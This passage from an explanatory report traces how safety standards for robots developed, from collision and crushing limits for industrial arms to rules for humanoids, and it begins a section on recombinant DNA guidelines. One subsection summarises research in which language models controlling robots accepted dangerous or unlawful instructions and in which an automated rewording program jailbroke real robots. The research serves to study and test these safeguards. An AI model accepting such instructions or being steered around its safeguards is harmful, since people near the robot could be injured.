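This levelling-off, or saturation, surprised the researchers, but simple mechanics explains it. The severity of a collision between two free bodies depends on their combined mass μ, given by 1/μ = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂, which is always smaller than the mass of the lighter body. The robot's mass here is its effective mass, the part that acts in the blow at the point of contact. The effective masses were about 4 kilograms for the light arm and 12, 67 and 1,870 kilograms for the factory robots. With a head of 4.5 kilograms, the combined masses are 2.1, 3.3, 4.2 and 4.5 kilograms.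 Once a robot's effective mass is much greater than the head's, extra mass hardly matters because the head bounces away.

The tests also showed that in a collision, the force on the head peaked and fell within 6 to 10 milliseconds, too quickly for any collision detector to reduce the impact. Padding helped, but making the joints more flexible did not, because the light arm's joints were already flexible enough.

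Haddadin and colleagues concluded that ISO's limits were too restrictive and made too few distinctions. However, the HIC was a poor test of this because it was designed to separate fatal car crashes from survivable ones, and car tests usually start at about 10 metres per second. The forces Haddadin and colleagues recorded were close to those that break bones in the face. Their simulations suggested that a heavy robot could break most facial bones at 0.5 to 1 metre per second, although the forehead could withstand about 2. The speed limit was therefore eight times stricter than necessary for a blow to the forehead, but only two to four times stricter for one to the cheek or jaw.

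Heavy robots were also more dangerous to the chest than to the head. A blow to the chest lasted more than 150 milliseconds because the trunk is heavy and slow to move away. At just over 4 metres per second, the two heaviest robots compressed the dummy's chest enough to kill a person, even though the dummy was free to move. At 2 metres per second, the heaviest robot produced a reading at the boundary between very low and low injury.

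### Trapped body parts

None of this applies to someone who cannot move away. The operator who died in Michigan in 1984 was pinned against a pole. A union report on American car workers, which Haddadin and colleagues cite, found that most robot injuries involved trapping. The DLR researchers used the measurements from their robots to simulate such accidents, with each robot moving at 2 metres per second and braking as hard as it could after contact.

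| Robot | Total mass | Effective mass | Force on trapped upper jaw | Force on trapped chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLR light arm | 14 kg | about 4 kg | 1.2 kN | 0.7 kN |
| KUKA KR3 | 54 kg | 12 kg | 2.2 kN | 0.9 kN |
| KUKA KR6 | 235 kg | 67 kg | 5.1 kN | 2.8–2.9 kN |
| KUKA KR500 | 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | 23.6 kN | 14.3–15.5 kN |

The upper jaw breaks at about 0.66 kilonewtons, so even the light arm would break it at this speed. At 1 metre per second, the arm would exert about 0.6 kilonewtons and probably would not break the jaw. The largest robot would compress a trapped chest by at least 228 millimetres, which is about the full depth of a chest. The model cannot be accurate at that much compression, but the injury would certainly be fatal.

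### Could a slow robot crush someone?

A simple calculation shows that a robot could meet the 2006 speed condition and still crush a trapped person. Suppose that all of the robot's kinetic energy goes into squeezing the person's jaw, and that the jaw behaves like a spring. A robot with effective mass m moving at speed v has kinetic energy ½mv². A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores energy F²/(2k). Setting the two equal gives F = v√(mk).

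The jaw's stiffness is about 100,000 newtons per metre. At 2 metres per second, the formula gives 1.3 kilonewtons for the light arm, 2.2 for the KR3 and 5.2 for the KR6, all very close to the simulated forces. For the KR500 it gives 27 kilonewtons, compared with 23.6 in the simulation, partly because it leaves out braking. At ISO's limit of 0.25 metres per second, the KR500 would still hit the trapped jaw with about 3 kilonewtons, more than four times the force needed to break it, and the KR6 would come close to breaking it.

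These forces come from the robot's momentum alone, and the motors may keep pushing. The jaw breaks once the robot compresses it by 6.6 millimetres, which takes about 26 milliseconds at 0.25 metres per second. The three limits did not require a robot that met only the speed condition to stop pushing within that time. The 150-newton condition would have kept a steady push well below the force that breaks the jaw.

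The light arm could also push very hard while moving slowly. When an arm is almost straight, a small turn of its joints produces a strong push along its length, just as a person pushes hardest with nearly straight legs. In theory, the force grows without limit as the arm approaches a fully straight position, which engineers call a singularity. Haddadin and colleagues calculated that the DLR arm could break a trapped jaw if contact began within roughly the last 27 centimetres before that point. With collision detection set to react at 5% of maximum torque, the dangerous zone shrank to about the last 2 centimetres.

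In the next test, the arm pressed on the dummy's trapped head and chest while straightening, and neither reading passed the injury threshold. Either the chest gave way enough for the arm to pass through the straight position, or the arm's safety stop cut in when its joints reached their maximum torque. The greatest compression was about 12 millimetres, more than twice what the arm had caused in free collisions. These results are reassuring about one light arm with good sensors, but they are weak evidence about a heavy factory robot with a speed limit and no torque sensors.

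The 2006 standard contained more than the three limits. It had a separate clause on singularity protection and referred designers to risk assessment, so a manufacturer who ignored a crushing hazard because the tool moved slowly would have been reading it carelessly. But the three limits, like a single number, did not distinguish between a person who could step back and one who was trapped.

### German insurers write their own limits

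After only five years, ISO replaced its fixed numbers with a rule about process. According to Saito and colleagues, the 2011 editions listed several ways to protect people, including limits on power or force, but left details such as the speed limit to other standards or to the designer's risk assessment.

In 2011 Saito and his colleagues surveyed 36 robot manufacturers and 14 users in Japan. They found that 44% of the manufacturers and 36% of the users collected no information about accidents and near misses. Without that information, a company cannot assess risks well. They also found that 39% of the manufacturers had no design criteria for guards, although ISO had published standards on them.

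In 2009, the IFA, the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, published recommendations for workplaces with collaborative robots because it thought the standards did not deal adequately with collisions. KANBrief's *Safe workplaces involving collaborative robots* (2010), an article by two IFA researchers, says the insurers define a tolerable collision as one that does not break bones, damage muscles or joints, or cut deeply enough to cause bleeding. The institute searched the medical literature for forces and pressures that would meet this definition, set limits for every region of a simple body model, and checked some of the limits in the laboratory.

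The insurers then commissioned the University of Mainz to collect better data by mapping the pain threshold across the body, in consultation with the ISO working group on industrial robots. The study measured pain because researchers cannot ethically injure volunteers to find out when injury begins. The Mainz researchers slowly pressed a small, angular plunger against 29 points on 100 people and recorded when the feeling of pressure turned into pain. They finished their report in December 2014.

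DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) gives the resulting limits, which ISO had adopted the year before in its technical specification ISO/TS 15066. The pressure limits come from the Mainz study. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to prevent even the mildest injury on the medical scale. A robot has to satisfy both because a sharp edge can hurt with little force, and a padded arm can spread a heavy blow over enough skin to keep the pressure low but still harm the tissue underneath.

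The table below gives some of the force limits for a trapped body part.

| Body region | Force limit |
|---|---|
| Face | 65 N |
| Abdomen | 110 N |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N |
| Chest | 140 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N |
| Upper arms and elbows | 150 N |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N |

The limits for most regions are twice as high for a free impact, in which the person can recoil. This allowance does not apply to the head, and DGUV advises designers to keep the robot away from it altogether.

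These limits cast some doubt on the DLR researchers' complaint that ISO had been too strict. The 2006 force limit of 150 newtons was higher than the new limits for six of the twelve body regions, and more than twice as high for the face. It was also the same for sharp and blunt objects, although Haddadin and colleagues had themselves reported that a knife penetrates bare skin at an average of 76.5 newtons, about half the force ISO allowed.

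ISO presented the limits in ISO/TS 15066 (*Robots and robotic devices*) as provisional. They appear in an annex labeled "informative", which means they are guidance rather than requirements, and ISO wrote in the introduction that it expected the values to change in later editions. The committee included robot manufacturers and had members from 24 countries, according to Drives & Controls, and took about six years to finish the document.

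### How fast may a robot move?

A factory cannot set a robot's controller directly to 280 newtons of impact on the chest, so the specification gives a way to turn force limits into speeds. It uses the same spring model as the calculation for the trapped jaw, but takes account of the fact that the person can move away:

v = F/√(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

Here v is the highest permitted speed of the robot relative to the person, F is the force limit for a free impact, k is the stiffness of the body part, m_H is the mass of the body part and m_R is the effective mass of the robot with its load. For a robot with an effective mass of 15 kilograms that bumps someone's chest, the calculation has four steps:

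1. The chest has a mass of 40 kilograms, so 1/μ = 1/40 + 1/15, and μ is 10.9 kilograms.
2. Its stiffness is 25 newtons per millimetre, or 25,000 newtons per metre, so √(μk) is about 522.
3. The force limit is 140 newtons for a trapped chest, doubled to 280 for a free impact.
4. The highest permitted speed is 280/522, or about 0.54 metres per second.

This is just over twice the 2006 limit. The same calculation for the effective masses of three of the robots DLR tested gives these results:

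| Effective robot mass | Combined mass μ | Highest permitted speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kg (DLR light arm) | 3.6 kg | 0.93 m/s |
| 67 kg (KUKA KR6) | 25.0 kg | 0.35 m/s |
| 1,870 kg (KUKA KR500) | 39.2 kg | 0.28 m/s |

For a blunt blow to the chest of a person who is free to move, the 2006 speed limit of 0.25 metres per second was almost right for the heaviest robots but nearly four times too strict for the light arm that DLR had designed to work beside people. The formula never gives a limit below 0.28 metres per second, however heavy the robot, so the 2006 limit would have protected the person's chest from such a blow. The closeness of the two figures is probably a coincidence. Even under the formula, the light arm could not move at 2 metres per second, which the DLR researchers considered a desirable speed for working with people.

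Sharp edges greatly reduce the permitted speed. The pressure limit for the breastbone in a free impact is 240 newtons per square centimetre. If the 15-kilogram robot carries a part that touches the chest over only half a square centimetre, the permitted force falls to 120 newtons and the speed to 0.23 metres per second, slightly below the old limit. The engineer has to repeat the calculation for each tool and each part of the body the robot might reach. The formula also does not cover trapping, which DGUV says usually determines the design because hands and forearms get caught against tools and workpieces.

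### Is pain the right criterion?

Pain is a useful criterion partly because researchers can measure it safely. Fryman and Matthias point out that researchers cannot measure the onset of injury directly and have to infer it from medical publications. A robot that never causes pain should also rarely cause injury, which leaves a safety margin for older workers, unusual contacts and errors in the model. Avoiding pain may also make workers more willing to stand beside the robot.

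The margin between the limit and an injury can be very large, however. The limit for a trapped face is about a tenth of the force that breaks the upper jaw. A manufacturer who wants faster robots can reasonably ask why rare, brief pain should be unacceptable if it causes no injury. If a shared robot is too slow, a factory may put a faster one behind a fence, which may be just as safe but gives up the benefits of people and robots working together.

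The pressure limits are also less protective than the word "threshold" suggests. DGUV explains that they correspond to the third quartile of the Mainz results. If "third quartile" has its usual meaning, three-quarters of the measured thresholds were at or below the published limit, so most of the volunteers would already feel pain at that pressure. A committee could defend this choice because pain begins well before injury, but it should not tell workers that the limits make contact painless.

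Another weakness is that the Mainz researchers pressed slowly, while a moving robot strikes quickly. The rule that doubles the limits for free impacts came from two earlier publications, one from Japan and one from Germany, which suggested a factor of at least two. DGUV considered the rule cautious enough but said more research was under way.

The IFA and the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation have since measured force and pressure limits for blunt and fairly sharp blows in impact tests, some of which swung a pendulum against people's forearms. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* explains that engineers can use these limits to check the older estimates, and that the researchers sent the results to the standards committees. It also describes a less rigid criterion, in which the permitted strain is either the start of pain or the start of injury, such as swelling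 or a small bruise, depending on the risk of collision in a particular job.

### The 2025 edition

In 2010 the IFA researchers expected the new limits to become part of the main robot standard within three years, but it took fifteen. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 incorporated ISO/TS 15066 into its second part, which covers complete robot installations.

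The committee also dropped the term "collaborative robot". KANBrief's *Revision of EN ISO 10218, Safety requirements for industrial robots* (2023), which describes the final draft, reports that experts no longer think such a robot or a "collaborative" speed exists. Only an application can be collaborative, because an arm that is harmless with a rubber gripper may be dangerous with a screwdriver. A summary on StandICT.eu of an American report on test methods also warns that a robot with force limiting is not safe "out of the box".

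The draft also brought back three simple limits, and this time a robot has to meet all of them. A robot belongs to Class I, which has much lighter requirements, if it weighs no more than 10 kilograms, exerts no more than 50 newtons and moves no faster than 0.25 metres per second. The 50-newton limit is lower than even the 65-newton limit for a trapped face. Most industrial robots exceed at least one of the three limits and fall into Class II, which has the full requirements.

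### Research that followed the limits

The Mainz study is the clearest case of research prompted by a robot standard. The insurers commissioned it to supply limits that the standards lacked, and the ISO working group advised on it. The study was needed mainly because ISO had allowed people and robots to share a space. The insurers therefore had to know how much contact was safe, and would have even if the 2006 standard had contained no numbers. They also had a financial reason to find out, since they pay for workplace injuries.

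The force and pressure limits also created demand for measuring devices, which few factories would otherwise have had a reason to buy. To check a robot against the limits, an engineer needs a device that gives way like a body. DGUV describes one with padding, interchangeable springs and a sensor that takes at least 1,000 readings a second. The springs range in stiffness from 10 newtons per millimetre for the abdomen to 150 for the forehead. The IFA later used data from the impact studies to develop a device that behaves more like human tissue.

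Three decades after Japan first regulated industrial robots, Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2014) investigated what the country's unexplained limit on motor power meant for a person standing beside a robot. They ran a robot at about 80 watts of motor power, measured how hard it pushed on an operator, and considered how risky that force was. Saito and his colleagues built a demonstration robot to show Japanese companies how to monitor speed and standstill. It could detect an unwanted movement of 0.4 millimetres or less.

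The DLR crash tests are a weaker example of a standard influencing research. The researchers criticised ISO's limits and proposed a standard set of crash tests for future rules. But Haddadin had already studied injury measures in 2005, before ISO published the limits, and other groups were working on collisions in 2004. DLR was also building an arm to touch people, so it would have had to find out whether the arm was safe even without ISO's limits.

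The effect of the limits on controllers is also uncertain. To work under force limits, a robot normally needs reliable monitoring of its force, speed and position, and DGUV specifies how dependable these functions must be. Having to prove this to an inspector probably led manufacturers to build the functions into commercial controllers. However, DLR's torque sensors and collision detection came from research already under way in 2006. When ISO/TS 15066 appeared, the technology chief of Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer, told The Robot Report that his company already had systems that fitted the specification. If so, the new limits did not require the company to change those systems.

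For many factories, the standard mattered mainly because it permitted closer work between people and robots. Fryman and Matthias wrote that companies interested in such work had avoided even exploratory projects because no standard supported them. In Japan, the obstacle had been the fence rule, and 42% of the companies in the 2011 survey expected to allow collaborative operation. The Japanese ministry changed its interpretation of the rule two years later, partly because of that survey.

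## Old rules applied to humanoids and language-driven robots

The contact limits that ISO published in 2016 apply to an arm on a fixed or stable base. Like most rules for factory robots, they rest on two assumptions. One is that stopping the machine makes it safe, because an arm bolted to the floor stays in place when the power goes off. The other is that an engineer can list in advance what the robot will do, because it repeats a fixed program.

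The first assumption does not hold for a two-legged humanoid, which may fall when it loses power, nor does the second hold for a robot that plans its own actions from spoken instructions. Several committees are now writing rules for these robots, but manufacturers have already shipped tens of thousands of humanoids.

### Why a humanoid falls when it stops

A machine's safe state is the condition it must enter when something fails. For most industrial robots this is a stop with the power off, but on a walking robot the same response can cause an accident:

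1. A worker presses the emergency stop, and the controller cuts power to the motors.
2. If the joints have no brakes, the hips and knees give way and the robot collapses.
3. If the joints have brakes, they lock, and the robot becomes a rigid figure on two small feet.
4. A rigid figure stays upright only while its centre of mass is above the area its feet cover. In the middle of a stride the centre of mass is often outside that area, and the robot relies on its next step to catch itself.
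5. The robot cannot take that step without power, so it topples.

Prather and Keller (2025) conclude in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* that engineers must assume a humanoid with locked joints is unstable. They wrote for a study group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes standards. The average humanoid in their survey was 163 centimetres tall and weighed 66 kilograms, enough to trap a small child or an older person underneath.

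A rough estimate of how fast a falling humanoid could hit someone comes from treating it as a uniform rod of height h that tips over around its feet. When it has leaned to an angle θ from the vertical, its top is moving at v = √(3gh(1 − cos θ)), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot 1.63 metres tall, that is 3.7 metres per second at 45 degrees and 6.9 metres per second at the floor. The speed at the floor is almost 28 times the limit that ISO set for shared workspaces in 2006. A real robot bends as it falls, so these speeds are approximate, but limiting the speed of its arms would not slow the fall.

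Engineers can keep the power on until the robot reaches a stable position. Digit, a humanoid made by the American company Agility Robotics, does this when someone presses its emergency stop, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Machinery standards already called this a category 1 stop, so the old rules were still partly suitable. But the method fails if the fault is in the battery or the software that keeps the robot balanced. The robot may also have to step sideways or swing an arm to stay upright, and could hit someone while stopping.

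Engineers also lack a good way to state how reliably a robot balances. ISO 10218 requires a factory robot's most important safety functions to reach "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. This measure suits parts that fail at random, but a humanoid can slip on a wet floor while every part is working. A robot that takes 3,000 steps an hour and loses its balance once in a million steps would fall about once every 333 hours, even if no part failed. Prather and Keller recommend also measuring how often the robot succeeds at a task in realistic conditions. They cite self-driving cars, which have a standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction.

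Experience so far cannot show whether humanoids are safe near people. Agility's robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). Even if none had failed dangerously, we could be 95% confident only that such failures happen less than once in about 22,000 hours. All Digit models before the newest also had to work behind barriers, so those hours provide little evidence of how they would behave near people.

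### Instructions nobody listed

A factory robot may weld the same joint all day, but a language-driven robot receives requests such as "clear the table", which a language model divides into steps. If the robot has 20 skills and can apply each to 50 objects, it can perform 1,000 different actions and 1,000⁵, or a million billion, sequences of five actions. Most of these sequences make no sense, but there are too many to check them all for danger.

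*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety research on robots that use AI, points out that an instruction with no harmful language can still lead to a dangerous action. Asking a robot to put a pan away is harmless unless the pan is hot and a child is standing by the cupboard. Checking the wording of the request therefore does not solve the problem. Weng, Chen and Sun had this kind of danger in mind when they wrote about "open-texture risk" in 2009, before language models could direct robots.

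*LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) tested several highly rated language models for discrimination and safety. To test for discrimination, the researchers described people by characteristics such as nationality, religion or disability and had the models make decisions a robot might face, such as how close to stand, which facial expression to show or how to help in a rescue. The models labelled people described as "mute" untrustworthy, but not people described as "able-bodied". To test safety, the researchers gave the models dangerous or unlawful instructions in ordinary language, including one to take away a person's mobility aid. Every model accepted at least some instructions it should have refused.

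The study measured what the models wrote, not what a robot then did, and developers have since replaced many models of that period. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues tested real machines in *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), using a program that reworded harmful requests until a model accepted them. It often succeeded in 100% of attempts on a self-driving system, a wheeled research vehicle and a commercial robot dog. This is a harder test of the safeguards than a plain request, because the rewording is designed to defeat them.

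Robot constitutions may make a model refuse more of these requests, but they cannot guarantee that it will. Feng and colleagues recommend adding separate software that checks each planned action against the robot's physical limits and surroundings and blocks unsafe commands as the robot moves. Azeem and colleagues suggest approving a robot only for particular places and tasks if nobody can show it is safe in general. This would partly restore the old assumption, because listing the hazards of one warehouse is much easier for an engineer than listing those of every home.

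A narrow approval still requires evidence from real use. *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026) quotes Erikk Cass of iMerit, who estimates that humanoid companies are about ten years behind self-driving car companies in their systems for learning from failures. iMerit sells data services to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

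### How many humanoids are in use

Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. Counterpoint Research counted just over 22,000 worldwide and expected more than 50,000 for the year, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives an estimate of about 19,100. A Chinese industry alliance claimed that Chinese companies alone had shipped over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

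As with factory robots in 1982, people disagree about what to count. *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026) reports that the Chinese manufacturer Unitree objects to its competitor Agibot counting wheeled robots with a human-like upper body as humanoids. In Counterpoint's breakdown by use, cited in the same article, 33.6% of the robots went to entertainment, 27% to research and data collection, 12.8% to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics. Factories and warehouses therefore received about 3,900 of the 22,000. The rival estimate puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70%, perhaps because "commercial" includes work such as guiding visitors.

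None of these figures shows how many humanoids work within reach of people or how many plan from spoken instructions. Agility, one of the best-known American manufacturers, had robots at only nine customer sites in September 2026.

### The new standards

The table shows the main documents and their status in late 2026.

| Document | Covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE study group report | Recommendations for humanoid standards | Published September 2025, advice only |
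| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | Committee draft |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots | 2014 edition, with a revision drafted for service robots generally |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machinery sold in the European Union | Law, due to apply from 20 January 2027 |
| Chinese mandatory standards | Humanoid robots | Nine proposed in December 2026 |

The IEEE group began work in 2024. Its chair, Aaron Prather, told ANSI (2024) that standards bodies used to wait until a robot was on the market, but that humanoids were developing too quickly for that. The group found that ISO's specialised robot safety standards are all written for robots whose base is fixed or stable without power. One American standard for mobile robots does not exclude legged robots, but it covers tipping only when a load is too heavy or too far from the base.

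Prather and Keller recommend starting with measurement, because no published standard contained a test method specifically for humanoids. They propose six kinds of test: standing still while being pushed, walking on uneven ground, carrying loads, handling objects, recovering from a fall and touching a person. A committee could then turn the results into minimum scores for particular jobs. They admit that a robot that passes these tests may still do badly in a real workplace, since nobody can write a test for every combination of tasks.

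ISO 25785-1 is meant to give manufacturers requirements they can follow. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It will not cover robots in homes, shops or other places open to the public, or robots that a person steers entirely by remote control. A second part, which ISO has yet to develop, will deal with installing the robots for particular jobs.

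Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* dates the start of work on the standard to July 2025 and gives a three-year timetable, which would mean publication in about mid-2028. Novanta supplies robot components and takes part in the working group. According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, the committee was still reviewing the draft in September 2026, and 89 member countries were to vote on it afterward.

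According to the proposal published by MTA, a British manufacturing trade association, such machines were already working in industry, so the standard comes after first use. It could still count as early if ISO adopts it before a falling humanoid seriously injures anyone and before anyone properly measures the danger.

ISO refers manufacturers of home robots to ISO 13482. Prather and Keller quote its requirement that designers "minimize mechanical instability" due to failure or foreseeable misuse. For testing stability, the standard refers to methods for wheelchairs, which do not take steps or balance on one foot. Widening the standard to other service robots would cover more machines but would not by itself provide a test for walking.

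The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023 is binding law and deals more directly with unpredictable behaviour. If a machine is designed to change its behaviour as it operates with some autonomy, the manufacturer must consider hazards that may appear after sale. The law also requires an independent body to assess certain safety systems whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Lawyers could argue over whether that includes a model that stops learning before the robot is sold. DIN, the German standards body, lists a European version of ISO 25785-1 that committees began work on in January 2026. If the EU formally recognises the finished version, manufacturers can follow it as one way to show compliance with the law.

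China is planning more rules than anyone else. In August 2026 its industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). In December it proposed nine mandatory standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety, with 18 months to develop each, as 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026) reports.

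One of the nine, on ethics, would require robots to identify themselves as robots whenever they are switched on and bar them from encouraging users to become emotionally dependent on them, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*. Each robot would also carry a tamper-proof identifier. The British principles of 2010 contained a similar rule against deceiving users, and the drafters of South Korea's charter wanted every robot to be traceable. The Chinese drafters may not have used either document, but if they complete the standard, some of the same ideas will become enforceable.

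### A dispute at Figure AI

While these rules remain unfinished, companies largely have to decide for themselves how much force is acceptable. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California. He alleged, CNBC reported, that he had warned executives that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleged that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that the company had weakened a safety plan after showing it to investors. Figure had dismissed him in September, days after what he described as his most direct safety complaints.

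Figure said that it had fired him for poor performance and that his claims were false. A lawsuit gives only one side's account, so it cannot establish how dangerous the robots were. But the dispute shows a practical use for a standard. ISO's contact limits did not apply to walking robots, so neither side could point to a published test that a Figure robot had clearly passed or failed.

### Fences, wheels and lock-in

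If old standards have locked humanoid developers in, we would expect some to use fences or avoid legs even where they could show that a different design was safe. Prather and Keller report something close to this. They argue that following current standards would severely restrict what two-legged robots may do, because there is no agreed way to show that a task is safe, even if the robot can perform it. A factory that wants to comply has to separate the robots from people, which removes much of the reason for buying a humanoid.

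Separating robots from people takes up a lot of floor space. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, complained that a warehouse could not put plexiglass walls measuring 10 by 20 around each of 150 robots. If he meant feet, each enclosure would take up about 19 square metres. Prather and Keller describe an alternative, a clear zone around the robot with a radius equal to its height. For Agility's newest model, the 1.81-metre Digit 5, that would be about 10 square metres when the robot stands still, and more when it walks. The zone would move with the robot, but people would still be too far away to hand it anything.

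However, legged robots can fall, which gives engineers reason to fence them off even without a standard. The earlier Digits would have been unsafe to stand beside whether or not the old rules applied.

The evidence that inherited standards led developers to choose wheels is weaker still, and there is no clear case of a developer giving up legs for that reason. A robot on a wide wheeled base stays upright without power, so it fits the existing rules better, and Claims Journal reports that legged humanoids are less predictable and riskier near people. These are good reasons to choose wheels, but Agibot's wheeled models seem to be part of a strategy of selling to several markets.

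Manufacturers are helping to change the rules. Agility contributes to ISO 25785-1 and to an American document on the same subject, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. Novanta says the ISO group wants to define safe outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. This makes lock-in less likely, but it also lets companies influence the requirements their own products will have to meet.

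Agility unveiled Digit 5 in September 2026, before ISO had finished its standard for balancing robots, and says people can work near the robot without barriers. Digit 5 moves away, stops or sits down when someone approaches. Sitting down is an important precaution because the robot weighs 129 kilograms, almost twice the average in the IEEE survey. An Agility representative had already said in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that the company had solved the problem of working safely near people. Until ISO publishes its requirements, customers have no international standard for balancing robots to check that claim against.

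Digit 5 keeps part of the older approach, a separate safety controller that can stop the robot or make it sit whatever its main AI system is doing. Agility may have chosen this partly because customers and inspectors already understand such controllers, but it is also a sensible way to limit the damage from a mistaken plan. The company seems to have kept this part of the old rules as a useful engineering habit, without having to keep a fence around the robot.

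Those rules apparently had little effect on Agility's early research. In *Built for the Real World*, Agility Robotics recalls that safety was "far from a priority" when it was a small academic team experimenting away from the public. Safety became central once the company began to sell robots. This supports Cihon's argument that market pressure does little to bring standards into basic research. Agility had already built its robots with two legs by the time customers began asking for a robot that could work beside people.

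## Recombinant DNA: safety rules for a hazard nobody had measured

Agility Robotics gave safety little priority while it was a small academic team. By contrast, in July 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. The experiments had not hurt anyone, and nobody knew how dangerous they were. The following February, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on conditions for resuming the work. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines that all researchers it funded had to follow.

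The pause was therefore an early norm, and the guidelines were an early standard. Most of the feared hazards turned out to be very small, so people still disagree about whether the rules achieved anything.

### What biologists feared

A biologist makes and copies recombinant DNA in three steps:

1. An enzyme cuts DNA at a particular sequence, which frees a piece containing the wanted gene.
2. Another enzyme joins this piece to a vector, which carries it into a cell. A common vector is a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry in addition to their chromosome.
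3. A bacterium takes up the plasmid and copies it as it multiplies, so that every cell in a large culture can contain the gene.

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and his colleagues joined bacterial DNA to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes cancer in animals. They planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan in a course she was taking, and her teacher there, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment.

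Grace (2015) recounts these events in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wanted to know what the case could teach people preparing for risks from AI. She interviewed Berg, his fellow organiser David Baltimore, and the Harvard geneticist George Church, who did not attend Asilomar. MIRI published her conclusions with a warning that nobody had independently vetted them.

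Berg's first method took great skill, but in June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a scientific meeting about a much easier one that could join DNA from any two organisms. Berg told Grace that the new method made the work simple enough for a high school class. People who had never handled dangerous microbes could now make new ones.

Biologists worried that *E. coli* carrying a cancer gene might spread from person to person, that a strain might produce botulinum toxin, or that antibiotic resistance might pass to bacteria that cause serious disease. One scientist hoped to give *E. coli* genes for digesting cellulose so that people could get more calories from plants. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss pointed out that such bacteria might also destroy the roughage that keeps the bowel healthy. Unlike a robot, an escaped bacterium can multiply, so a laboratory might be unable to reverse an accidental release.

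### The pause of 1974

The scientists who had heard Boyer voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The academy appointed a committee under Berg, which met in April 1974. According to Time's *Doomsday*, other scientists had by then requested plasmids for the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

In a letter to the journal *Science* on 26 July, the committee asked scientists to defer experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that used DNA from animal tumour viruses. It asked only for caution with a third class of experiments. The committee kept the list short partly because it thought other scientists would be more likely to accept a short one.

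Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as universally observed. Grace reaches the same conclusion, relying partly on an account by Berg and Maxine Singer, another of the organisers. Berg and Singer had an interest in remembering the pause as a success, and nobody inspected laboratories to check. But the requests for plasmids show that some scientists wanted to do the experiments and had the means, so the norm was binding if they held back because of the letter.

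### Four levels of containment

The Asilomar conference met from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that its purpose was to review the science and discuss how to deal with the hazards. About 150 people came, including more than 50 from outside the United States and about 15 journalists.

On the last evening, lawyers explained the legal consequences that scientists and their institutions could face if the research harmed someone. Berg thought this changed the outcome greatly, because people who had seen little need for rules now felt they had to recommend something. The organisers tried to avoid a vote because they expected to lose it, but the participants insisted on one, and no more than five or six people opposed any part of the draft.

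Five organisers set out the recommendations in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975). They proposed to match the strictness of containment to the estimated risk of each experiment:

| Level | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazard is well understood and very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
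| Low | Creates new types of organism that are unlikely to be more harmful | No sucking liquid into pipettes by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that produces fine droplets |
| Moderate | Might create an organism that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves, low air pressure to keep microbes in, weakened bacteria and vectors |
| High | Might create a severe hazard | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria and vectors that can grow only in the laboratory |

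A biologist who wanted to copy random pieces of frog DNA in bacteria could use the low level, with the safest bacteria and vectors available. Monkey DNA needed the moderate level, because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. For the time being, the organisers advised against some experiments at any level, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

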